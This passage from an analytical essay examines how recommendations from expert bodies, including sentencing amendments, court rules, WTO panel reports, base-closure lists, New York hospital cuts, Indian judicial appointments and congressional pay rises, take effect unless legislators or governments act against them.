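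This rate overstates how often Congress accepts important changes, because it includes minor amendments that few legislators would spend time trying to block. Of the seven amendments in 2026, one is technical, another adjusts monetary amounts for inflation, and a third deletes 26 provisions that no court had applied in five years.

It is fairer to count batches of amendments than single amendments. Amendments took effect on nine dates between November 2012 and November 2024, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supplement to Appendix C* (2024), and Congress blocked none of the amendments in those batches. They included a general reduction in the guidelines for drug offences in 2014, which was neither technical nor obscure.

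The 1995 rejection arose from the difference in sentences for crack and powder cocaine. In 1986 Congress had set long mandatory minimum sentences for drug dealing, and it took 100 times as much powder as crack to trigger the same minimum. The Commission built the same ratio into its guidelines. After nearly two years of study it concluded that the ratio was too high, partly because it punished small crack dealers more severely than the people who supplied them with powder.

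All seven commissioners wanted to abandon the 100-to-1 ratio but disagreed about what should replace it. Four voted to treat equal quantities the same and to add longer sentences for dealers who used weapons, injured people or employed children. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (1995) reported in its newsletter that the other three thought these additions did not fully cover the extra harm connected with crack. On 1 May the Commission sent Congress 27 amendments, including this change and a rewrite of the money laundering guidelines that tied sentences more closely to the underlying crime.

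The Department of Justice opposed both changes and on 12 May sent Congress a draft bill to stop them. Senator Spencer Abraham introduced a bill to block them in September, with support from senators of both parties. Both chambers passed it, and President Clinton signed it on 30 October, two days before the deadline. The other 25 amendments took effect on time.

Opponents were able to enact a statute because President Clinton agreed with Congress. Had he sided with the Commission, they would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. It also helped that Congress could reject amendments individually, so legislators could oppose lower crack sentences without giving up new penalties they had requested in a 1994 crime law.

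The Commission continued to work on both subjects after the override. Congress ordered it to make new recommendations on cocaine, within limits set by law. At a hearing that December, Bill McCollum, who chaired the House subcommittee on crime, said he hoped the rejection would not put "any chilling effect" on attempts at reform, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1996). The Commission sent Congress a different revision of the money-laundering guidelines in 2001 and a modest reduction in crack sentences in 2007. Congress let both take effect, and in 2010 it reduced the ratio in its own statute to 18 to 1.

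The Commission may have made a smaller reduction in 2007 because it had learned what Congress would tolerate. Attitudes to crack sentences had also softened by then, so the smaller reduction was only one possible reason for the better reception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Commission and Congress can consult before the Commission submits its amendments, which may help the Commission judge how Congress will respond and avoid a rejection. When they do consult, Congress can influence a guideline without a recorded override.

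### Court rules and the intervention of 1973

Federal courts make their procedural rules in a similar way, under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934. A committee of judges, practising lawyers and academics drafts a rule and publishes it for comment. The rule then goes to a second committee, then to the judges' national policy body, and finally to the Supreme Court. The Court now sends approved rules to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect no earlier than 1 December unless Congress legislates otherwise.

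Congress has seldom stopped rules that the Supreme Court sends it. Its most important intervention came in 1973, after the Court submitted the first complete set of rules on what evidence federal courts could hear. The Court sent them in February, to take effect on 1 July. The dispute was mainly over 13 rules on privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of court. The draft gave the government broad protection for official secrets but included no general privilege for what patients tell their doctors. It reached Congress as the Watergate scandal was making government secrecy a national issue.

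Congress passed a short statute providing that none of the rules would take effect until Congress expressly approved them, rather than trying to settle each disputed rule before the deadline. President Nixon signed the statute on 30 March. In the terms used here, it turned a default-binding recommendation into an approval-required one. Legislators then spent almost two years on the text. They kept much of the committee's work but replaced the 13 privilege rules with a single rule that largely left the subject to judges. The revised rules took effect in July 1975.

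Voting for more time made a high threshold easier to meet, because members who disliked different parts of the draft could all support a delay even if they could not have agreed on replacements. Any legislature that can pass a statute before the deadline can still do the same, so the threshold for stopping a long recommendation is somewhat lower than it looks.

Congress also changed the procedure for future evidence rules. The 1975 law let either chamber veto an amendment, a power that *Chadha* later made unenforceable and that Congress repealed in 1988. The law also required an act of Congress for any new rule on privilege, such as one about a lawyer's confidential advice, and that requirement survives. Legislators made this exception only for privilege because it was the subject on which they were least willing to let a rule take effect without their approval. Amendments on other subjects,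 such as expert witnesses, still take effect if Congress does nothing.

Congress has occasionally delayed or rewritten other rules, including changes to criminal procedure in the mid-1970s and, in 1982, a new method of delivering lawsuits by post. Most court rules, like most sentencing amendments, take effect as drafted.

### Unanimity: from GATT to the World Trade Organization

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, a panel's report on a trade dispute was not legally binding until governments adopted it, and one government, usually the loser, was enough to prevent that. When the WTO took over in 1995, the rule changed so that a report could be stopped only if all governments agreed, including the winner.

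The best figures on blocked reports come from Robert Hudec, a trade lawyer who served on several panels. Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, found that 12 of the last 29 GATT panel reports, issued between 1990 and 1995, were never adopted, including six of the last nine. The vetoes stopped under the WTO, and governments have not rejected a report by consensus since.

The old system worked better than the fall from 12 in 29 to zero suggests. Hudec calculates that GATT successfully dealt with more than 80 per cent of the disputes brought to it in the 1980s, even though the losing side could block any ruling. Governments usually felt pressure to comply whether or not they had formally adopted the report. They also knew that using the veto freely would weaken a system they might need themselves.

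That restraint disappeared in the 1990s. By the end of 1990 negotiators had agreed on the stronger WTO procedure, so a government that blocked a GATT report would damage only a system that was due to be replaced. Hudec calls these "free" vetoes. Under the model, governments objected more often because the burden of objecting fell. The figure of 12 in 29 therefore reflects the system's final years rather than the normal effect of a veto.

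Governments gave up the veto more to stop the United States from acting alone in trade disputes than out of confidence in the panels. In December 1988 they had reviewed the rules and chosen to keep the veto, believing that disputes went better when the losing side took part willingly. But that year the United States had strengthened Section 301, a law under which it punished trading partners on its own judgement. When other governments protested, American officials replied that GATT was too slow and too easily blocked to protect the United States. The other governments offered a stricter procedure if the United States would stop acting alone, and negotiators settled the main terms within a year of the 1988 decision.

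Governments brought many more cases under the new procedure. Hudec counts 15.8 a year between 1990 and 1993 and 29.7 a year between January 1995 and May 1998. He would have expected about 19 a year if the earlier growth had continued. Complainants may have had more faith in a ruling that the other side could not block. The WTO agreements also covered subjects that GATT had not, including services and intellectual property, so there were more obligations to dispute.

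Lawyers disagree on how much credit the voting rule deserves. The book chapter *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2004) credits the rule with producing what was probably the most effective system for judging disputes in international law. Hudec put more weight on political will and doubted that governments had become any more willing to obey. Both views can be right, because adopting a report and complying with it are separate steps. The new rule made adoption almost automatic, but the losing government still had to change its law or face retaliation.

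The old veto did more than protect losers. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) recounts how the European Economic Community described the dilemma in 1988. Letting a government block a report made it the judge of its own case, but removing the veto might bind it to an interpretation of the treaty that it had never accepted.

Negotiators tried to have panels settle disputes while reserving binding interpretations of the treaty for the members collectively. A member that disliked a panel's reading could accept the result of the case and then ask the other members to correct the law for the future.

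In 30 years the members have not adopted any such interpretation. Lamp identifies three obstacles that GATT governments did not face. A member must start a separate procedure, since a protest at the adoption meeting has no legal effect. It must propose a better interpretation, whereas a GATT government could simply reject the panel's. And it must persuade three-quarters of the members, or in practice all of them.

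A 1991 draft of the correction procedure would have allowed members to adopt interpretations by majority vote. Andrew Stoler, who negotiated for the United States, recalled that his side feared developing countries would use their numbers to undo the agreement, and that it had the article drafted so that nobody could use it. The United States later became the fiercest critic of the WTO's judges but had no practical way to overrule them.

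One long dispute concerned zeroing, a method of calculating duties on goods sold abroad too cheaply. Officials ignore the sales made at higher prices, which makes the average underpricing look larger. The WTO's judges repeatedly ruled against the United States for using it. Lamp argues that members could have avoided decades of litigation if they had clarified the rule after the first case. The United States instead complied as narrowly as it could, and eventually stopped new judges from joining the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. A losing government can now keep a report from becoming binding by appealing it, so it has regained much of the blocking power it gave up in 1995.

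### Whether a high threshold makes review a formality

Critics of high thresholds can cite all these records. They can argue that if the reviewer almost never has the votes for an override, the expert body is governing, and the reviewer's power to intervene mainly makes that body look respectable. On this view, the designers would have been more honest to create a body whose decisions were simply binding.

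The reply is that the reviewer keeps control of the rare case that matters most. Richard Conaboy, who chaired the Sentencing Commission in 1995, made a version of this argument to Congress weeks after it rejected his proposals. He said legislators gained by leaving complex or politically difficult questions to the Commission, as long as they kept the right of final review, and that their review made the system accountable to the public.

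Congress's record supports this reply. It passed a statute before the deadline in 1973, when the main dispute was over government secrecy, and in 1995, when it was over crack sentences. Both were matters of wide public concern. If the Sentencing Commission's decisions had been binding, crack and powder cocaine sentences would have been equalised in November 1995. The power of review therefore changed the law, whether or not it improved policy.

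The same cases also show the limits of the reply. Both Presidents signed the bills, and in 1995 the President's Justice Department had asked Congress to act. Neither case shows what happens when most legislators oppose a recommendation and the President supports it. The President can then veto the bill, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto and keep the recommendation in force, however high the stakes. Requiring a statute to stop a recommendation therefore works when nearly everyone in power dislikes the recommendation, but works poorly when they are divided over it.

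WTO members' formal power to reject a report is close to useless, because the government that won the case can block the rejection and has every reason to do so. An important ruling is no easier to stop than a minor one, and may be harder, because the winner has more to lose. The members' other route, adopting a binding interpretation, has proved no more usable. The United States gained leverage by other means.

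Designers can reduce the problem by excluding anyone with a direct stake from the vote, as the European Union does when it fines a government. If WTO members excluded both parties to a dispute, the winner could no longer block a consensus against a report alone. Consensus would still be difficult, because allies and other governments with similar cases might refuse to join it.

They can also set one threshold for forcing a discussion and a higher one for an override. The ECB's Supervisory Board takes most of its decisions in writing, usually giving members at least five working days to respond. If three voting members object to that procedure, the item goes on the agenda of the next meeting, which forces a discussion but does not defeat the draft. A WTO member that opposes a report must submit written reasons at least ten days before the meeting, and the other governments can still adopt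 the report after hearing the objection.

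## Recommendations that must be accepted or rejected whole

If legislators can amend a list of unpopular measures, they can remove the items one by one until none are left. A package rule prevents this by making them accept or reject the whole list. It suits cases where each member wants to remove one item but most would rather have the whole list than nothing.

### Three closures and ten districts

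Suppose a legislature has ten members, one for each district, and a commission recommends closing military bases in districts 1, 2 and 3. Each closure saves taxpayers $20 million a year, or $2 million per district, and costs the base's own district $15 million. If all three bases close, districts 1 to 3 each lose $9 million overall and the other seven each gain $6 million. In a vote on the whole list, seven members support it and three oppose it.

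Now suppose the members vote on each base separately, and saving a base takes six votes. The members for districts 1, 2 and 3 agree to vote for each other's bases, so each base needs three more votes. To get them, the three offer each colleague support for a local project worth $5 million to that colleague's district. Voting to save one base costs the colleague's district $2 million, and voting to save two costs $4 million, so the district gains either way. The three need nine votes from their seven colleagues, which they get if five colleagues trade one vote each and two trade two each.

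All three bases then stay open. Each of the seven other districts has given up $6 million for a project worth $5 million, so all seven would have done better under the original list, although each trade was worth making when it was offered.

Under a package rule, the same three members need three colleagues to join them in rejecting the entire list. Rejection would cost each colleague's district $6 million, more than the project is worth, so the colleagues refuse. The package therefore survives, although members could have traded votes to remove any one of the bases if each had been voted on separately.

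The rule does not protect every list. If the local projects were worth $7 million each, the three members could trade for enough votes to defeat the package too. A list of six bases would fail without any trading, because the members from the six districts that would each lose $3 million would have enough votes to reject it. A commission therefore has to keep the number of losing districts below the override threshold. That threshold is high in Congress, which has to pass a statute to stop the list.

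### Why no major base closed between 1977 and 1988

The Defense Department once closed bases much as it liked. Between 1960 and 1969 it announced 954 closures and other changes to bases and completed all but two, according to *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010), a study of base-closure commissions as a model for cutting federal spending. Members of Congress whose districts lost bases complained, and in 1977 Congress made permanent a law that required the department to notify it of any large base being considered for closure and to study the environmental effects first.

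Representative Richard Armey, who wrote the first commission bill, complained in 1988 that an environmental study of a base closure could take two years and cost over $1 million. Opponents could then go to court and demand another study. The Defense Department closed no major bases between 1977 and 1988. Members of Congress had stopped the closures without voting for any particular base, and they could say they were protecting the environment.

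Armey's first bill, in 1987, would have let a commission propose base closures and the Secretary of Defense choose among them. The House rejected it by 197 votes to 192, partly because members feared that the administration would pick bases in its opponents' districts, as Presidents Johnson and Nixon were reputed to have done. The 1988 law made the Secretary accept all of the commission's recommendations or none. This rule eased legislators' fears about the administration and also stopped them from trading with each other.

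### How a list became binding

The details changed between rounds. In 2005 the process had five steps, as Lepore (2012), in *Military Base Realignments and Closures*, told Congress on behalf of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO):

1. On 13 May the Defense Department sent its list to the commission. GAO's *Military Bases* (2005) counts 222 recommendations, made up of 837 separate actions.
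2. The commission held hearings and voted on each recommendation. It could approve, change or reject any of them and add others. It reported to the President on 8 September.
3. The President could approve the commission's list as a whole or return it for revision. If he had not approved a list by 7 November, the process would have ended. President Bush approved the first version on 15 September.
4. Congress then had its 45 days to disapprove the list. It did not, and the list became binding on 9 November.
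5. The department had two years to start the closures and six years to finish all the work.

The experts could therefore change individual items, but the President and Congress could not. The law fixed the wording of Congress's joint resolution, which disapproved the recommendations "as submitted by the President" and left only the date blank. A resolution that a committee did not report within 20 days went to the full chamber anyway. Members could debate it for at most two hours and could not amend it.

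Under these rules, opponents could easily get a vote but would find it hard to win. The Congressional Research Service points out that a President who had just approved the list would probably veto a resolution against it. But even a lost vote let members make a public show of fighting the closures, as Senator Gramm had joked.

### The five rounds

Congress voted on a resolution of disapproval in every round, and none came close to passing. The table shows how each commission changed the department's list and how Congress voted. The data on changes are mostly from Brito, and the votes are from the Congressional Research Service.

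| Round | Main changes to the department's list | Vote on rejecting the package |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | None | House: 43 for, 381 against |
| 1991 | Removed 4 of 31 major bases | House: 60 for, 364 against |
| 1993 | Removed 9 bases | Senate: 12 for, 83 against |
| 1995 | Removed 5 bases and added 3 | House: 75 for, 343 against |
| 2005 | Cut major closures from 33 to 22 | House: 85 for, 324 against |

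In the House, the share of votes cast for rejection rose from 10 per cent in 1989, on the 1988 list, to 21 per cent in 2005. Even in 2005, opponents were far short of a majority and of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The 1988 commission recommended closing or sharply reducing 11 major bases, along with 80 smaller sites. Over all five rounds, the lists covered 424 bases or parts of bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). That total includes realignments, in which a base stays open but loses some of its units or work. Counts of major closures depend on the definition. For 2005, Roll Call's *Who Made Who* gives 24 instead of 22.

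The 2005 commission rejected or modified about 14 per cent of the department's recommendations, but its list had a third fewer major closures than the department's. The 14 per cent figure therefore understates how far the commission departed from the department on the decisions that mattered most to local people.

The first four rounds cost about $25 billion and the 2005 round cost $35.1 billion, according to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012). GAO put the yearly savings from the 2005 round at $3.8 billion. The department claims savings of about $12 billion a year from all five rounds, which leaves roughly $8 billion for the first four. On these figures, the first four rounds would recover their cost after about three years of full savings, and the 2005 round after about nine.

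GAO examined the $12 billion figure in 2022 and thought it was probably no longer valid, and the department admitted that its records were incomplete. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, tried to correct for problems in the department's estimates and estimated an average of $13.8 billion a year after inflation for 2012 to 2023. Neither figure makes the closures look like a bad investment overall. However, the cost of the five rounds has continued to rise, partly because of pollution at former bases, and had reached $64.5 billion by 2020.

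### Why the 2005 round cost $35 billion

Earlier rounds mostly closed bases that the military no longer needed. In 2005 the Secretary of Defense also wanted to reorganise the forces and have the Army, Navy and Air Force share more facilities. The resulting list moved more than 125,000 people, many of whom needed new buildings.

The commission had expected the round to cost $21 billion. Most of the overrun came from construction, which cost $24.5 billion instead of $13.2 billion. Construction for the four earlier rounds combined had cost less than $7 billion. GAO traced 72 per cent of the total overrun to 14 of the 182 recommendations.

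The largest overrun came from moving the work of Walter Reed, the Army's best-known hospital, to an enlarged naval hospital in Maryland and a new hospital in Virginia. The commission expected this to cost $989 million, but it cost $2.7 billion, partly because Congress asked in 2008 for "world-class" facilities. More generally, the department had told the commission that the bases receiving people had enough room and adequate existing buildings. After the list became binding, the department found that many of these bases needed new construction.

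The package's expected net savings fell sharply as a result. In 2005 the commission expected it to save $35.6 billion over 20 years, after subtracting the initial costs and discounting later savings. By 2012 GAO's figure was $9.9 billion.

The Defense Department chose some of the extra spending. Lucian Niemeyer, an assistant secretary of defense, later said the department had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings, and that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the costs. His remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The limits that kept legislators from saving local bases had also made it easier for the department to expand its projects.

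### Whether politics still shaped the lists

A package rule stops bargaining over the final list, but interested people can still try to influence what goes on it. Brian Kehl's 2003 dissertation, which Brito summarises, found signs that they succeeded. In 1991 the commission removed four major bases from the department's list, and three of them had a senator from their state on the Armed Services Committee. In 1993 it removed nine bases, and eight had a senator from their state on either that committee or the one responsible for defence spending. In 1995 the same was true of all five bases it removed.

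These counts are suggestive, but they need to be compared with the bases that stayed on the lists. States with many bases are likely to have senators on the defence committees, so a large share of those bases may also have been in such states. Unless that share was clearly lower, the pattern does not show that the commissioners were doing favours.

Kehl also gives evidence about the department itself, whose draft list was leaked to *The New York Times* in 1993, about a week before the commission was due to receive it. Legislators lobbied hard, and the department took three Californian bases off the list. One of them, McClellan Air Force Base, appeared among the closures in 1995.

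Local governments also learned how the process worked. By 2005 Texas had a "strike force" of officials to lobby the commission, and other places had hired retired officers and former commissioners. Kehl thinks the first round escaped most of this pressure because it was quick and contained the easiest cases. The law gave the first commission less than three months, although its members had been working since May 1988.

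Weakening the final reviewer had given people more reason to lobby whoever wrote the recommendation, as with the European Union's deficit fines. But some political influence over which bases close is a smaller problem than the complete halt in closures before the commissions.

### New York's hospitals

Some later bodies that copied the base-closure model never began work, but New York State used the model to close hospitals. In 2005 its legislature created a commission under Stephen Berger to decide which hospitals and nursing homes should close, merge or shrink. The state's Health Commissioner could already limit or revoke a hospital's licence if the public did not need its beds, but legislators wanted a separate body to review the whole system.

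On 28 November 2006, the commission recommended closing nine hospitals and reorganising 48 others, which would remove 4,200 beds, or 7 per cent of the state's total. The Health Commissioner had to carry out the report unless the governor declined to send it to the legislature with his approval, or both chambers voted by 31 December to reject it in its entirety. The court set out this default rule in *St. Joseph Hospital of Cheektowaga v. Novello* (FindLaw), its ruling on a challenge by one of the nine hospitals.

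Governor George Pataki sent the report to the legislature with his approval on 5 December. The legislature did not act on it, and the recommendations gained the force of law on 1 January 2007.

Rejection required less support than in Congress, because a majority in each chamber was enough and the governor could not veto the result. The package still survived, which suggests that its survival did not depend on a very high threshold for rejection. But legislators had less than four weeks to act, and rejection was expensive. People's World, a left-wing news outlet that opposed the cuts, reported that it would cost the state $1.5 billion in federal health funding and complained that elected representatives could not amend the report. The judge in the hospital's case held that legislators were still free to turn down the money, however unattractive that was.

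By the 30 June 2008 deadline, all but 18 of the 81 affected hospitals and nursing homes had complied or made significant progress, as KFF Health News' *Most New York State Hospitals, Nursing Homes Reach Deadline for Downsizing, Merging* reports. The state changed the licences of the other 18 itself.

The result still differed from the package. The state expected to remove 3,400 hospital beds by 2010, 800 fewer than the commission had recommended, according to The New York Sun's *Hospital Bed Cuts To Fall Short of Berger Recommendations*. Of the five hospitals due to close in New York City, three had closed or stopped admitting patients, and two were still negotiating with the state over how to comply. Officials could adjust some details while carrying out the report, without letting legislators reopen the list. That flexibility is useful when a recommendation proves impractical, but it also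 gives an influential hospital another chance to avoid complying.

### Bad items in a good package

A package can include bad recommendations along with good ones, and the people who vote on it cannot remove the bad ones. The 2005 list is the best evidence for this complaint. When the commission approved its 182 recommendations, it expected 30 to cost more than they would save over 20 years. By 2012, GAO expected 75 to do so.

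Not all of these were mistakes, because the law required the commission to put military value ahead of savings. The commission acknowledged in its report that some of the department's proposals would never pay for themselves. But some of the department's recommendations combined several closures, and GAO found that this made it hard to see the costs and savings of each closure.

Defenders of the package reply that if Congress could strike out the 75 losing recommendations, it could strike out any of the others. Experience before 1988 supports their argument, as does an experiment in the defence law for 2019, which let the department close a base if the state's governor asked and local governments agreed. No state had asked by April 2019, although the law was then less than a year old.

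Congress can review items separately without deadlock, however. In 1995 it rejected two sentencing amendments and let the other 25 in the same batch take effect. Sentencing rules apply nationwide, so few legislators have a special reason to protect any one of them, whereas every base has a representative and two senators who do. The argument for all-or-nothing review is therefore strong for bases and hospitals but weak for most technical rules.

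Even for bases, the argument for accepting or rejecting the recommendations whole was better in the early rounds than in 2005. Closing a surplus base is a fairly simple decision, and one bad choice does limited damage. Some of the 2005 recommendations were large building programmes whose costs nobody knew, and Congress had to accept them to get the closures. The commission could have handled those projects separately without weakening the protection for the closures.

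A package can also be corrected without letting legislators pick from it. The President could return the list to the commission, which could then fix an error and resubmit the whole list. The department later proposed barring recommendations that would not produce savings within 20 years. A law could also send any project back to the commission if its cost rose above a set limit, which would have sent Walter Reed back long before its cost nearly tripled.

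### Why Congress has refused another round

The Defense Department asked for a new round in each of its budgets for 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. The department has not asked since 2017. Congress has also regularly barred a new round in its annual defence laws, even in years when the department did not request one.

Congress's refusal to approve new rounds is usually attributed to the cost and complexity of the 2005 round. That cannot be the only reason, because Congress had already turned down requests in 1998 and 1999 (National Journal, 2017). Legislators also had reason to doubt the Defense Department's figures. In 2017 the department estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the method too inaccurate to give a reasonable estimate. A 2020 report found that the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little space. It also explained that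 adding up spare space can mislead, because 14 headquarters buildings that are each 20 per cent empty do not have room for another headquarters.

A base-closure list takes effect if Congress does nothing, but no commission exists until Congress passes a law to create one. Members who fear for a local base therefore have their best chance of saving it before a round begins, when inaction protects every base. Once the list appears, they are a minority trying to defeat a package that most of their colleagues can accept.

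Bases remain valuable to the places that have them. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon invited states to compete for a new base that would house 15,000 to 25,000 service members and their families, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to choose site for new US base by June 2027*. In August the department, now called the Department of War, asked Congress for the power to sell military real estate after giving the defence committees 14 days' notice, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*. The plan would not use a commission, and legislators would again deal with one site at a time.

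### When a package makes no sense

Packaging recommendations together helps when they share a benefit but each has a determined opponent. The savings from closing one military base are too small for most legislators to fight for, but the savings from closing 30 are large enough.

Parole decisions are not connected in this way. If California's parole board sent the governor 20 grants as a package, and one of the prisoners was still dangerous, the governor would have to release all 20 or none. Each prisoner's freedom should depend on the facts of that prisoner's case. Combining the cases would also let the board hide a poor decision among good ones, and there would be no vote trading to prevent, because the governor decides alone.

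The same applies to product bans in patent cases, trade disputes and decisions about individual banks. An official who objects to a ban on one company's phones should not have to block a ban on another company's batteries. Separate review makes it easier to stop each recommendation, but in these cases the decision-maker can judge one without undoing the rest.

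## Deadlines, waiting periods and delay

A recommendation can take effect by default only if there is a deadline after which the decision-maker's silence counts as consent. Until then, the decision-maker may still be considering the recommendation. The review window sets that deadline, so how officials count the days can determine whether the recommendation becomes binding.

### Counting the days

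The decision-maker's time limit may start when the advisory body sends its recommendation, when the decision-maker receives it, or when the file is complete. In 1987 a difference of one day decided whether members of Congress got a pay rise. A commission had recommended new salaries, and President Reagan sent Congress a reduced version, which would take effect unless Congress disapproved it within 30 days. His proposals reached the Capitol on 5 January, but the new Congress did not meet until the next day. The House voted against the rise on 4 February, which was day 31 counting from the delivery and day 30 counting from the first meeting.

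Opponents of the pay rise sued, arguing that the President could not transmit proposals to a Congress that had not yet met. In *Humphrey v. Baker*, federal judge Oberdorfer (1987) ruled that delivery to the offices of the two chambers was enough, even though the House had no Speaker that day. He also saw a danger in the government's view that the President had to sign a disapproval within the 30 days. A President could send proposals during a recess and then veto the disapproval, leaving Congress no time to override. A short deadline can therefore make an override harder even if the number of votes required stays the same.

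Some laws pause the deadline for events that neither side controls, as Congress did by not counting long recesses toward the 45 days it had to act on base closures. Other laws let one side decide whether to extend the deadline. Under the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the government had 180 days to respond to an application for a new drug and could take longer only if the company agreed.

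Most recommendations have no effect while the decision-maker can still act, so a base recommended for closure stays open and a prisoner recommended for release stays in prison. A decision can also take effect provisionally. The 1938 drug law required the government to give notice and offer a hearing before suspending a drug that proved dangerous after it went on sale, so pharmacies could keep selling it in the meantime. The 1962 law let the responsible cabinet secretary suspend a drug immediately if it was an imminent hazard and hold the hearing afterwards. Provisional effect makes sense when waiting is dangerous and the decision is easy to undo, so it would make little sense for base closures.

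A review window limits the decision-maker's delay but not the advisory body's, and the default cannot take effect until that body has reported. President Nixon appointed the second federal pay commission in December 1972, too late for it to report by 1 January, according to a document in the CIA's public archive. It reported the following June, and Nixon sent his proposals to Congress with the next budget, in February 1974. The Senate rejected them in March. Dwyer (1982), in *Congressional Pay*, notes that the system then allowed no further proposal until the 1977 financial year, unless Congress passed a new law.

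### India's judges and the missing deadline

In India, a committee of senior judges called the collegium chooses new judges, and the government then formally appoints them. Hindustan Times' *Recommended, reiterated, rearranged*, an opinion article that criticises both the judges and the government, traces the judges' power through Supreme Court rulings. In 1993 a nine-judge bench held that the Chief Justice's opinion, formed with senior colleagues, prevails over the government's. The government may return a name once, but it must appoint the person if the judges repeat the recommendation. A 1998 ruling set the Supreme Court's collegium as the Chief Justice and the four most senior judges. Parliament tried to replace this system with a commission that included the law minister, but the Court struck that down in 2015 by four votes to one.

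A repeated recommendation is legally binding, but nobody becomes a judge until the government issues the appointment. In April 2021 the Court said the government should do so within three to four weeks of the repeated recommendation. If the government misses that deadline, the appointment does not take effect automatically, so in practice the recommendation works like one that requires approval. Hindustan Times' *4 High Court Chief Justice appointments yet to get govt nod* reported in November 2026 that the written procedure still had no outer time limit.

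OrissaPOST reported that 23 repeated names were waiting at the end of 2021, some of them first recommended in 2018. The Jharkhand Story reported 70 pending recommendations in September 2023, including transfers between courts and seven repeated names. In 2025 the Supreme Court put the number at 29, according to The Tribune's *With Collegium recommendations pending, SC urges government to clear judicial appointments*. The latest count, from The Tribune's *25 Supreme Court Collegium recommendations for appointing High Court judges pending*, is 25. The backlog has shrunk, though the counts do not all cover the same kinds of recommendation.

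Saurabh Kirpal has waited the longest. Judges of the Delhi High Court proposed him for a judgeship in October 2017, but the Supreme Court's collegium put off its decision three times and backed him only in November 2021. The government returned his name a year later. The collegium repeated its recommendation, and he is still waiting. A deadline for the government would not have prevented the first four years of delay, because the judges themselves caused it.

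Delay also lets the government pick from a list it has no formal power to amend. In January 2018 the collegium recommended K.M. Joseph and Indu Malhotra together for the Supreme Court. The government appointed Malhotra and returned Joseph's name. Joseph joined the Court that August, after the collegium insisted, but ranked below two judges it had recommended six months after him. Since the most senior judges form the collegium, such a delay can affect who chooses later judges.

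The government can also avoid the 1993 rule by never returning a name to the collegium. In September 2022 the collegium proposed moving S. Muralidhar to head the Madras High Court. The government approved another transfer from the same resolution but did not respond to this one, and the collegium withdrew it after nearly seven months. On 14 April 2026 the collegium recommended two lawyers for the Kerala High Court. The government appointed one of them ten days later and left the other pending, according to Bar and Bench's *Judicial Appointments Tracker* (2026).

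Two lawyers have proposed treating the government's silence as consent. Prashant Bhushan suggested a six-month limit in 2024, as Millennium Post's *Collegium not a search committee* reports, and K.C. Kaushik suggested 60 days in The New Indian Express' *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*. The government's top lawyer told the Court in 2024 that each delayed case had its own complexities, according to Hindustan Times' *Not a search panel*. Complexity is a reason to let the government return a name with an explanation, which it can already do, but not to let it wait indefinitely.

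A deadline might work better in India than in Maryland, where the governor met the 180-day limit by refusing nearly everyone. If the Indian government returned every name, it would still have to appoint anyone the collegium recommended again, provided a second deadline applied at that stage.

The strongest reason for a deadline is to protect individual nominees, and the independence of the courts, from a government that would rather not explain its objections. A deadline would do much less to fill vacancies. The Tribune counts 304 vacancies among 1,122 high court posts, so appointing all 25 nominees would fill about 8 per cent of them. S.R. Singh, a retired judge, told The New Indian Express that the search for a successor starts only after a judge retires, and that the file then passes between courts and ministries for a year or more.

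### How Congress let a deadline pass

Legislators can also use a deadline to get something they want without voting for it. Members of Congress set their own pay but are reluctant to be seen raising it. Under the pay commission system that began in 1967, they could receive a rise by doing nothing. Congress changed the effect of inaction three times, in 1977, 1985 and 1989. The table draws on Dwyer's 1982 account and Dwyer (2004), in *Salaries of Members of Congress*.

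| Year | If Congress did nothing | Proposed pay for members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Rise took effect | $42,500, from $30,000 | Took effect |
| 1974 | Rise took effect | $52,800 by 1976, from $42,500 | Senate rejected it |
| 1977 | Rise took effect | $57,500, from $44,600 | Took effect |
| 1981 | Rise lapsed | 16.8% increase | Both chambers rejected it |
| 1987 | Rise took effect | $89,500, from $77,400 | Took effect |
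| 1989 | Rise took effect | $135,000, from $89,500 | Both chambers rejected it |

Three of the five proposals that were binding by default took effect, while the only one that needed approval failed. Six cases are too few to measure the effect of the default, especially as the rises varied in size and, before 1977, one chamber alone could stop them. The events of 1987 are better evidence of how members used the default.

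The plan in 1987 was for senators to vote against the pay rise and for everyone to receive it anyway, according to *Pay issue raises hob in House* in The Christian Science Monitor. Opponents in the Senate disrupted the plan by attaching their disapproval to a bill that provided $50 million for homeless people, which House Democrats did not want to delay. On 3 February, the last day of the period for disapproval, the House voted 221 to 17 to adjourn, without recording how each member voted. *House Members Deftly Back Into a Pay Raise* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) quotes Representative Vic Fazio, who helped to arrange the adjournment, saying that a vote for a pay rise gave a member's opponents "a home run every time".

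The day after the deadline, the House passed the homeless bill with the disapproval still in it. Members had now opposed the pay rise but still received it, an extra $12,100 a year. The Senate voted to repeal the rise, but the repeal never became law. In the appeals court's decision in *Humphrey v. Baker*, Starr (1988) observed that Congress had "failed by one day" and could still pass a law to change its pay.

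House leaders tried to use the deadline in the same way in 1989. Speaker Jim Wright polled members in confidence and found that 54 per cent thought the proposed $135,000 salary was fair, but 57 per cent did not want to vote on it. Senator Christopher Dodd, one of five senators who refused to vote against the rise, described the private mood as "vote 'no' and take the dough". The Los Angeles Times article *Senate Rejects Pay Hike but It's Still Alive* reports both the poll and Dodd's remark.

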